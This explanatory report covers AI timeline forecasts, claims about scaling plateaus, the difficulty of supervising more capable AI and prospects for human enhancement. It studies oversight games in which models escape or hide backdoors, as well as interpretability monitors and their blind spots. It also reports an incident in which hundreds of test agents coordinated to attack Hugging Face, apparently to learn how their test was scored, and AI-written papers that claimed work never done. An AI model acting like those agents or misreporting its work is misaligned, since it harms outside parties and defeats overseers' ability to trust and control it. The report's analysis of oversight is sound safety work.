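| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
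| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. Both men had shortened their estimates of how quickly time horizons were doubling. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to cut from three years to one the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need. That was a judgement rather than a measurement, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) acknowledges that the authors' final views rest only partly on their modelling.

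In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) introduced a simpler method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If u is the present speedup and the excess over 1 doubles every d months, then after t months the speedup is

1 + (u − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speedup of 20 for an automated coder. The speedup's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. But the result depends on the present speedup, which nobody has measured well. The same formula gives 13 months with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026, and 44 months with 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure.

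The August update also compared the original scenario with events and found that they were moving at about 70% to 90% of its pace. The scenario's largest error was predicting much more public concern about AI than one regular survey had found. China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and the leading American developers had weaker security than it described. Naam notes that the scenario also predicted that AI would be completing tasks of several months by now, whereas the longest horizon METR has measured for a public model is 27 hours.

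However, the authors had been too cautious about acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's report that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, a speedup that came five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given under a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

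They reached these dates in several ways. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 after they discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. This procedure is fragile because, in the most aggressive version of the model, it leaves fewer than one simulation in 25, and a model that gave METR's finding such a low probability may be wrong in other ways too. The authors looked for the cause of the mismatch and reached no firm conclusion. The methods are also not independent, because several use Anthropic's staff surveys or METR's estimate. METR itself thinks the true figure could be as low as 1.3, before considering how much of that is due to AI.

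Others who take the same evidence seriously are less confident. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some forecasters are overreacting.

### Clark's forecast

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a similar forecast in May 2026, before METR's investigation. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) gave at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be powerful enough that it "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he gave a 30% chance for 2027. He did not expect it in 2026, though he thought a demonstration with a smaller model might come within a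 year or two.

Clark relies mostly on public benchmarks. In September 2024, the best AI system scored about 21.5% on the hardest part of CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research from its code. By December 2025 the best score was 95.5%. On MLE-Bench, which uses data-science competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% to 64.4% in 16 months. He argues that AI advances mainly through methodical work, in which researchers enlarge a system, find what breaks and fix it. If so, AI could automate most of its own development without radical new ideas, though more slowly than with them.

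He acknowledged the weak point, that AI had produced few striking new ideas. In one project that attempted about 700 open mathematical problems, the mathematicians involved found only one of the 13 solutions interesting. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis six months later removed much of that doubt about mathematics. The rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment are a better reason for doubt about AI research, because the agents failed to judge what evidence would settle a question.

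Clark also has a financial interest in how people see Anthropic. *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times, notes that the company was preparing one of the largest share sales in history when it called for the option of a pause, but judges its leaders sincere. Clark also has better information than outsiders, because he sees unpublished work. His essay uses public evidence, which readers can check. The word "plausibly" is harder to deal with, because people could disagree in 2028 about whether a system qualified.

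### Claims that scaling had hit a wall

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. Other outlets published similar reports, and Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Many commentators concluded that AI progress as a whole was reaching a plateau.

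The reports were largely right about pretraining at the time. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, and the company's pretraining loss changed little until GPT-5.3. But capability kept rising because developers had found another way to improve models. Within weeks of the reports, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, from 2% to 24%.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasts from 421 people with what happened in 2025. The AI Digest, an educational website, recruited the forecasters mainly through social media and its newsletter.

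| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recalls that forecasts shortened sharply after the first reasoning models, then lengthened in the second half of 2025 until many were later than before those models appeared. Between April and November, Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved from 2031 to 2035. Greenblatt took GPT-5, released that August, as evidence that OpenAI expected weak returns from more pretraining. Assuming that time horizons doubled every 170 days, he calculated that AI would complete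 month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years, though he had little confidence in the extrapolation. At the 3.6-month doubling time METR now estimates, the same growth would take about two years and seven months.

People who claimed that AI had hit a wall therefore mistook a plateau in one method for a plateau in AI as a whole. This could happen again, but a replacement may not always arrive as quickly as reasoning models did, since they were already in development when gains from pretraining slowed.

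### Forecasts of acceleration

Predictions of rapid progress have also failed. By September 2026, the anonymous website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) listed five well-known predictions as settled, four of them wrong. Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected AI to write 90% of code by then. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Amodei's prediction may have been early rather than wrong, at least for his own company, where Claude was writing over 80% of the code by May 2026.

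Other forecasts underestimated how fast AI would improve. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the statistician Nate Silver predicted in a 2025 podcast that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. By July 2026 the institute's analysis suggested that AI had caught up with superforecasters, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants.

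Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 is harder to score. Mowshowitz reports that he expected AI progress to run at only 1.15 to 1.3 times its earlier pace, which looks far too low against METR's central estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic. If he meant the speedup due to AI alone, however, the bottom of METR's range implies about 1.24, which is within his range. He was probably still wrong about Anthropic. He may have been roughly right about OpenAI, since the pace on its index, about 17% above Epoch AI's longer-run estimate, would fit his forecast.

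Accurate short-term forecasts do not show who is right about a takeoff. In the 2025 survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as those who expected it later. Both groups can predict the same test scores and still disagree about what the scores imply for real research. The respondents were also unusual, since half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They overestimated how much the public would worry about AI but underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by almost half, predicting $16 billion a year when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

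Forecasters who agree may also be relying on one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how closely connected they are. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, and METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Many of the alarmed forecasts of November 2026 also followed the same report, from which Anthropic had removed the most important evidence. If METR overestimated the acceleration, those forecasts will probably all be wrong. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, also has a cause to promote, the slowdown in its AI 2040 proposal. In 2025, however, it moved its forecast dates later, although earlier dates would have helped that cause more.

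The forecasts that would best separate the two sides fall due at the end of 2027 and 2028, but some may never get a clear result. Lifland and colleagues' forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI development. If companies or governments do slow it and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, the forecast will remain untested.

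## How well people can supervise more capable AI

If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, its supervisors have about a year to prepare. Supervision gets harder in three ways as AI improves. Supervisors may be unable to tell whether the work of a much more capable system is any good. If new systems follow each other quickly, developers may finish the next one before anyone has finished testing the last. And AI systems may produce far more work than anyone can read.

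If AI capabilities plateaued, the gap between AI systems and their human supervisors would stop growing, though it would not close, and evaluators could study the same systems for years. But people might still fall behind on the work these systems create, because companies could run more copies of them and use them more widely. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks, faster than people could patch them.

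Under steady progress, all three strains grow. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons lengthen about 1.8-fold during a three-month evaluation. In a fast takeoff at ten times that speed, they would lengthen about 300-fold in the same period, so the results would describe a system long out of date. By then AI systems would also be doing nearly all the research, and at most a few thousand people would be available to supervise them.

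### What a capability gap costs

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures how oversight depends on the gap in capability between overseer and AI by having language models play games against each other. In each game, a "Guard", usually the weaker model, tries to catch or contain a "Houdini". In Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret enemy among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program for a hidden fault. In Wargames, the Guard tries to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping, while a third model narrates what happens.

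Each model gets one rating for playing Guard and another for playing Houdini, on the Elo scale used in chess. If the ratings are G and H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. One rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

These ratings depend on the models' general ability, but sometimes differently for each role. In Debate, more capable models were better judges, but as debaters they were no better at winning the judge over. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard. Engels and colleagues expect skill at any game to stop rising at some point, as it does in noughts and crosses. Oversight might therefore still work across a very large gap in ability if extra ability doesn't help the supervised system at the task.

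Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the Houdini's general rating was 400 points above the Guard's. They took general ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers and the votes are converted into ratings on the same scale.

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
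| Wargames | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is worse than it looks, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. In all four games, success generally falls further as the capability gap widens.

These figures are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. The games are simple, and the models, all from 2025 or earlier, attacked only because a prompt told them to. The Guards were all AI models, so the experiment does not measure how well a person would do in that role.

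### Supervision in stages

The estimates already assume the best available use of a strategy that many developers hope to rely on. People would supervise an AI slightly more capable than themselves, and once they trusted it, it would supervise a stronger one, and so on up to the most capable system. This makes the capability gap between supervisor and AI smaller at each step, but the strategy fails if any step fails.

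Suppose a Guard (the supervisor) has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini (the model being supervised) of equal general ability. Suppose also that the target Houdini is capable enough to cancel that advantage, so direct supervision works 50% of the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each of the two steps works 76% of the time, and both work 58% of the time. With two intermediate models, overall success falls to 56%, because the extra step adds more risk than the smaller gaps remove. If the Houdini has the advantage at equal general ability, intermediate models do not help.

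The same arithmetic applies to successive generations of AI. If each new generation brings a probability p of losing control permanently, and generations arrive at intervals of τ, Engels and colleagues calculate that the chance of still being in control falls to half after

τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − p)

| Time between generations | Half-life of control if p is 10% | Half-life of control if p is 1% |
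|---|---|---|
| One year | 6.6 years | 69 years |
| Three months | 20 months | 17 years |
| Two weeks | 3 months | 2.6 years |

The table treats p as fixed, but it would probably change with the speed of progress. If two-week generations each brought only a small improvement, each would be less risky than a yearly one. But in a fast takeoff, each two-week generation could bring as large an improvement as a yearly one does now, with much less time for testing, so p would rise as τ fell. During a plateau, no new generations would arrive, so risk from this source would stop accumulating.

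### Training a strong model with a weak supervisor

Oversight also includes training, and people may one day have to train systems that know more than they do. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, including its mistakes. With their best method, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far better than its supervisor but below its own full ability. The weak model's answers could show GPT-4 which task to do, and GPT-4 already largely knew how to do it.

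Researchers score such experiments by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers. If the supervisor scores 60 and the strong model would score 80 if trained on correct answers, the strong model recovers half the gap by scoring 70 when trained on the supervisor's answers.

In Anthropic's 2026 successor to this experiment, two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. AI agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000 in computation. On the scale above, those results would be 64.6 and 79.4. But the agents' methods did not transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells.

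Researchers can calculate the 97%, or the equivalent figure in any experiment of this kind, only because they have the correct answers and withhold them from the supervisor. With a system that really was beyond human ability, they would not have those answers, so they could not tell whether the training had worked.

### When checking is easier than doing

People can sometimes supervise work they couldn't do themselves. Finding the two large prime numbers that multiply to a given number may take a computer years, but multiplying them to confirm the answer takes an instant. In such cases, the capability gap matters very little, because the check works equally well whoever found the answer.

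The most striking example is Claude and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which ran to 17.4 million lines, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. At ten seconds a line and 40 hours a week, one person would need about 23 years to read it. But the proof-checking software Lean could check every step, and the Lean community certified the proof the day after its release. Leonardo de Moura (2025), who created Lean, presents computer-checked proofs as a solution to a "trust bottleneck", because mathematicians can build on a proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

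People still have to check that the computer has certified the right theorem. A flawless proof is useless if its terms are defined wrongly, but definitions are much shorter than proofs. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already given a formal statement of the hypothesis, so mathematicians could check the statement well before anyone had a proof. AI can also make its own work easier to inspect. Anthropic later used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, which a person could read in a little over five weeks at the same speed.

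Most decisions about AI systems lack such a check, because nobody knows how to state the goal precisely. For example, "this model is safe to release" cannot be proved like a theorem, because it is a prediction about how the model will behave in situations its developers have not imagined and about what people will do with it.

One bad failure in testing is enough to show that a model is unsafe, but passing every test can't rule out later failures. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests, its developers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about three times in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that still allows up to about 300 failures daily. This bound holds only if real use resembles the tests, which is hard to guarantee when the model may be able to tell the two apart.

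### Judging safety research

If AI progress accelerates, people may need AI systems to do much of the safety research, and agents already do some of it. Somebody then has to decide which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make that judgement.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for safety experiments and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig's team kept only judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. For each of the remaining 92 pairs, a model had to pick the proposal that the researchers preferred.

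The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Other human researchers agreed with them on an estimated 77%. With so few pairs, the models' scores are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 agreed on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues suspect that models give too much weight to how closely a proposal answers the question.

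The human figure is also approximate. Baig and colleagues calculated it by taking scores for the two proposals from researchers who had not discussed them with the original scorers. Agreement rose to 83% when they counted only pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs. Before the discussions and filtering, agreement was only 53%. Experts barely agree about most safety proposals, so the benchmark covers the minority of cases where a consensus exists. A commenter on *TASTE* worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

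Newer models have not closed the gap. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two of them scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes scores as declining over time once a shortcut is removed, especially for OpenAI's models. A model that knew nothing about safety research would score about 50%, so one that reliably scored lower would have different views from the researchers. Mowshowitz suggests that the two may disagree about research philosophy, in which case the low scores do not prove the models wrong. But supervisors who cannot tell poor judgement from a legitimate difference of opinion have no good basis for handing the decision over to the models.

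Models do much better when a computer can score the outcome. In Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best experts. If both results hold up, automation will speed up the measurable parts of AI research before it speeds up the judgements that safety depends on, and the capability gap will widen faster than the methods for managing it improve.

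### More work than people can read

Even when people can judge each piece of work, there may be too many pieces to review. If Anthropic's engineers spent only as much time on review as they did before their code output rose eightfold, each line would get an eighth of the attention. Automated review helps, but the company found that its reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. The volume of code is also growing across the software industry. Programmers recorded about a billion code changes on the hosting service GitHub in 2025, and by mid-2026 they and their AI agents were recording 275 million a week.

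Reading a random sample of agents' work can catch common faults but is likely to miss rare ones. If agents complete 10,000 jobs a day and one of them is dangerous, a supervisor who reads 1% of the jobs has a 1% chance of seeing it. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes instead that machines check the many individual changes and people make the few decisions that matter most. This would save a lot of time, but it depends on someone recognising which decisions are important before an agent makes them.

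An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to supervise more capable AI. The company had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each meant to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A mistake in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible. The main aim of the attack seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. The attackers' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway.

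The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. One person working full time would need more than 14 weeks to read them at half a minute each. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents' work to read. They had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable".

This incident in a hacking test shows that many agents can act together in ways that a supervisor watching one at a time might miss. But only a small minority of the agents took part, and a single incident cannot show how often agents will behave this way elsewhere. The investigators' experience is also a warning about a fast takeoff, when there would be many more agents and less time to reconstruct what they had done.

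### AI as a checker

When AI produces more work than people can check, the obvious remedy is to have AI check it too. Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'* describes a Harvard test in which Claude reviewed 124 scholarly papers that people had already reviewed. Three former journal editors compared ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews and preferred Claude's 87% of the time. This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny, and an editor can prefer a review that misses the most important error.

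A Carnegie Mellon University study gives more reason for caution. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that nine AI systems each attempted 15 open problems in subjects such as plasma physics and materials science. Another AI checked the 135 resulting papers for scientific integrity, and about 114 failed. Most of these described work that the system had not done, and some gave figures that contradicted the system's logs. A checker with access to the logs can catch such contradictions without expertise in the subject.

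Scientific quality was harder to judge. Scientists who examined the AI judge's verdicts agreed with it every time on the direction of the research, but only about two thirds of the time on quality. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine contestants and came first, so its ranking deserves some suspicion.

Adding a person to an AI system does not always make it more reliable. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions.

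Suppose an AI gets 90 out of 100 cases right. A supervisor who corrects five of its ten mistakes but overrules nine of its correct answers lowers the total to 86. As the AI improves, it makes fewer mistakes for the supervisor to catch and gives more correct answers that the supervisor might overrule.

The experiments predate today's models, and supervision has purposes besides improving average accuracy. Several small errors may be worth accepting to prevent one disaster. But a person has to recognise the disaster in advance to prevent it, and the experiments give little reason to assume that people reliably will.

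### The loss of expertise

Supervisors also need skills that they may lose once AI does the work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures showing that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

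People usually learn to judge research by doing it. Anthropic says its staff typically begin with tasks somebody else has specified, then design their own approaches, and eventually decide which problems are worth working on. AI is taking over the early tasks first. The company's senior researchers developed their judgement before this happened, but their successors may never get the same practice.

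This loss of skill is slow, so it matters most under steady progress or a long plateau, when there would also be time to prevent it. Companies could have people do some of the work as training, as airlines make pilots practise flying by hand, though this would slow the companies down. A fast takeoff would be over before anyone's skills had faded much. Supervisors' knowledge would instead be out of date, because the systems they supervised would work differently from the ones they had learned on.

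### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Interpretability research tries to explain the calculations inside a neural network. In principle, it could show supervisors that a model was pursuing the wrong goal, even if its work was too advanced for anyone to check.

Jack Lindsey writes in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a model's mechanisms have proved difficult to explain completely. The team is turning to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text have been more successful, and Anthropic is building monitors based on these tools and already uses such monitors on its working systems. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Even 18 months may be too long in a fast takeoff, since progress reaches ten times its present speed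 after 17 months in the timetable by Chan and colleagues.

These translators can miss traits they share with the model they are examining. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about a model's internal activity, and researchers often make it from a copy of the model they want to examine. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes how Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues gave one model a fixation on Italian food and another a fixation on military submarines, then made an oracle from each. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but often missed its own. The same pattern appeared in 20 further models that had each learned a secret word. An oracle made from a different model avoids this blind spot, but developers would first need a trusted model capable enough to interpret the new one.

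## Whether human enhancement could keep up

Supervisors who cannot fully trust their tools could try to become more capable through human enhancement. Its value for oversight depends on how large the gain is and how long it takes before an enhanced person can start work.

### Embryo selection

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each one, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait. If the trait is intelligence, the clinic implants the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. The expected gain over a random choice is

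gain = expected best of n × spread of the predictions among siblings

The expected best of n is how far the highest of n random draws from a bell curve usually lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The spread depends on the score's accuracy. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and siblings have about half the genetic variance of the general population, so

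spread = 15 × c × √(1/2)

where c is the score's correlation with ability after subtracting the effects of family background.

The best commercial scores now reach a c of about 0.45, which gives a spread of 4.8 points. Choosing the best of ten embryos would add 1.54 × 4.8, or about 7 IQ points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, puts the median number of embryos in IVF at around five, which would reduce the gain to about 5.5 points.

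Even these figures may be generous. The 0.45 includes a correction for errors in short intelligence tests, and outsiders cannot check it because the method is a trade secret. RiotIQ, an IQ-testing site, describes research in which polygenic scores lost half their predictive power when used to compare siblings. A loss that large would cut the gain from choosing among ten embryos to about 4 points. A sceptical analysis, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, estimates a gain of 6 points even with a score much better than those then available. It compares this with the average difference of 8 points between one person's results on two IQ tests taken a month apart.

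Shulman and Bostrom (2014) used more favourable numbers in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. They put the spread among siblings at 7.5 points, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), so the best of ten embryos gains 11.5 points. In the formula above, that spread requires a c of about 0.71, so the score must explain half of the variation in people's intelligence. A score with a c of 0.45 explains about a fifth. Even with their idealised figures, Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years.

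Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. *How to Make Superbabies*, which argues for genetic enhancement, estimates a gain of 6 points from ten embryos, 10.5 from a hundred and 11.5 from two hundred. Some embryos also fail to survive storage, implantation or pregnancy, and the best one may be among them. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses using a 2016 score that would give a gain of about 3 points from ten embryos. The expected gain was only 0.4 points for one group of real IVF patients and 0.7 for another.

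These gains are predictions, and nobody has measured one in children born from selected embryos. The first baby chosen using scores for several traits was born in mid-2020 and is now six. A child from an embryo chosen today would turn 20 in 2047, and would still need training before supervising advanced AI.

Changes in living conditions have already produced gains of this size. *SRG 4*, another summary from the reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, reports that average IQ scores rose about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. Readers of the post suggest better nutrition, smaller families and less exposure to lead as causes. Further improvements would mainly help children, so the wait would be just as long.

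### Repeated selection and gene editing

Iterated embryo selection would fit many generations of selection into a few years. Researchers would turn cells from the best embryos into sperm and eggs, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat the selection. Shulman and Bostrom thought the sperm and eggs might mature in six months or less. If every round added their idealised gain of 11.5 IQ points, five rounds would add nearly 58 points in about two and a half years.

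The main obstacle is making human sperm and eggs from stem cells. *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry on the method, cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from such cells. A child born that year would need 20 years to grow up, so could not become a supervisor until 2053. Developing repeated selection would probably take longer than achieving a first birth. It is also unclear what would happen if selection pushed a trait far beyond its normal range, because the scores used to choose embryos are based on people within that range.

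Gene editing changes chosen parts of an embryo's DNA, so it does not rely on chance to produce a good combination. It works best when one gene has a large effect, but each variant that affects intelligence has a very small one. The variants that polygenic scores use to predict intelligence also may not be the ones that cause it. If each correct edit added a quarter of an IQ point, a gain of 15 points would require 60 correct edits with no serious damage elsewhere. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* judged that the technique did not yet scale beyond a few edits.

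Nobody has shown that gene editing makes a person more intelligent. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies born from edited embryos, which he had edited to try to protect the babies from HIV. He later spent three years in prison. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a New York company, Origin Genomics, that tests gene editors on stem cells taken from donated embryos and aims to prevent inherited diseases such as Huntington's. Using an edited embryo to create a baby is illegal in the United States.

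Others openly want smarter people, including some who worry about AI. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports on a meeting of about 100 people in Berkeley, California, where many were interested in editing embryos for intelligence as well as health. A co-founder of the group that organised it has ties to the community around LessWrong, an online forum where many users worry about the risks of AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has invested in another embryo-editing company, Preventive, according to the Slovenian article *Otroci po naročilu* on Bibaleze.si. Preventive says it does not currently plan to implant edited embryos.

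### Brain-computer interfaces

An implant could enhance an adult, so nobody would have to wait for a child to grow up. Neuralink, a company Elon Musk co-founded, uses a surgical robot to insert flexible electrodes into the brain. The electrodes record movement-related activity. When the user tries to move a hand, software turns the signals into cursor movements.

In November 2026, US regulators allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial of its brain implant, the kind of study a company needs before it can sell a device. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the participants will have ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. More than 30 people have joined the company's trials so far. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) gives the company's own results. Several paralysed participants have conveyed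 8 to 10 bits a second, the same range as an able-bodied person using a mouse. One exceeded 10 bits a second within a week. Others typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements.

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so 10 bits a second means choosing one of 1,024 such options every second. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour in general carries information at about this rate, although the senses take in about a billion bits a second. Neuralink's best results therefore restore a normal ability to people who had lost it, but do not yet take anyone far beyond it.

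Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* reports that Musk wants to link brains directly to computers to avoid a "bandwidth problem", the slowness of speech and writing. If Zheng and Meister are right, the limit lies in the brain, so a faster connection would not remove it. Discover's *The Information Entering Our Brains Dwarfs the Amount Coming Out* quotes their prediction that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second.

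The exact figure is disputed. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle interprets the same evidence as showing a limit of under 50 bits a second across many tasks. He works for the implant maker Paradromics, so he has a commercial interest in the question. Even if an implant raised a supervisor from 10 to 50 bits a second, that fivefold gain would be smaller than the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merged between 2024 and 2026.

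Sending information into the brain is no easier. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that a screen already delivers words to the brain very efficiently. To beat reading, an implant would have to connect new knowledge with the person's existing knowledge and beliefs, and scientists do not know how the brain stores these. Bostrom's book adds that each brain represents concepts in its own way, so one person's knowledge could not simply be copied into another.

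The estimate of 10 bits a second measures how quickly people make choices, not how good those choices are. An implant that gave a supervisor perfect recall could therefore improve oversight without speeding up the supervisor's choices, but nobody has built one.

### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would copy a particular person's mind into software. *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (Bostrom, 2014) describes the steps. Technicians would preserve a brain by freezing or a similar process, cut it into thin slices and photograph the slices through microscopes. Software would use the images to map the connections between neurons in three dimensions. Researchers would then add a model of how each type of neuron behaves and run the emulation on a powerful computer.

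Nobody has emulated a whole human brain. Bostrom thought it would require very advanced technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. He expected early attempts to produce a distorted, only partly human mind.

Unlike the biological methods, a faithful emulation would solve the problem of speed. If it ran ten times as fast as a brain, AI progress that was ten times faster would seem to it to move at today's pace. One trained supervisor could also be copied a thousand times. However, anyone who controlled the computer could alter the copies, and other people would have to trust a fast digital mind that was itself difficult to supervise.

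### AI tools as enhancement

Working closely with AI is the one form of enhancement that is already widespread. In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Bostrom and Sandberg count improvements to information processing outside the head as enhancement, and they credit computing with the most dramatic gains so far. AI tools don't require surgery or waiting for a child to grow up, and they improve whenever AI does. METR attributes most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace to these tools. Their effect on judgement is less reliable, since people working with AI have often made worse decisions than the better of the two working alone.

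The supervisor also comes to depend on the same kind of system they are supervising. Suppose a person catches 60% of serious faults and an AI checker catches 80% of those the person misses, so that together they catch 92%. If the checker is a copy of the model that made the faults and detects none of the faults the person misses, the total falls to 60%. It may fall further if the person relies on the checker and looks less carefully. A model from another developer would share fewer blind spots. An older, better-tested model might be easier to trust, but it would be less capable than the system it was checking.

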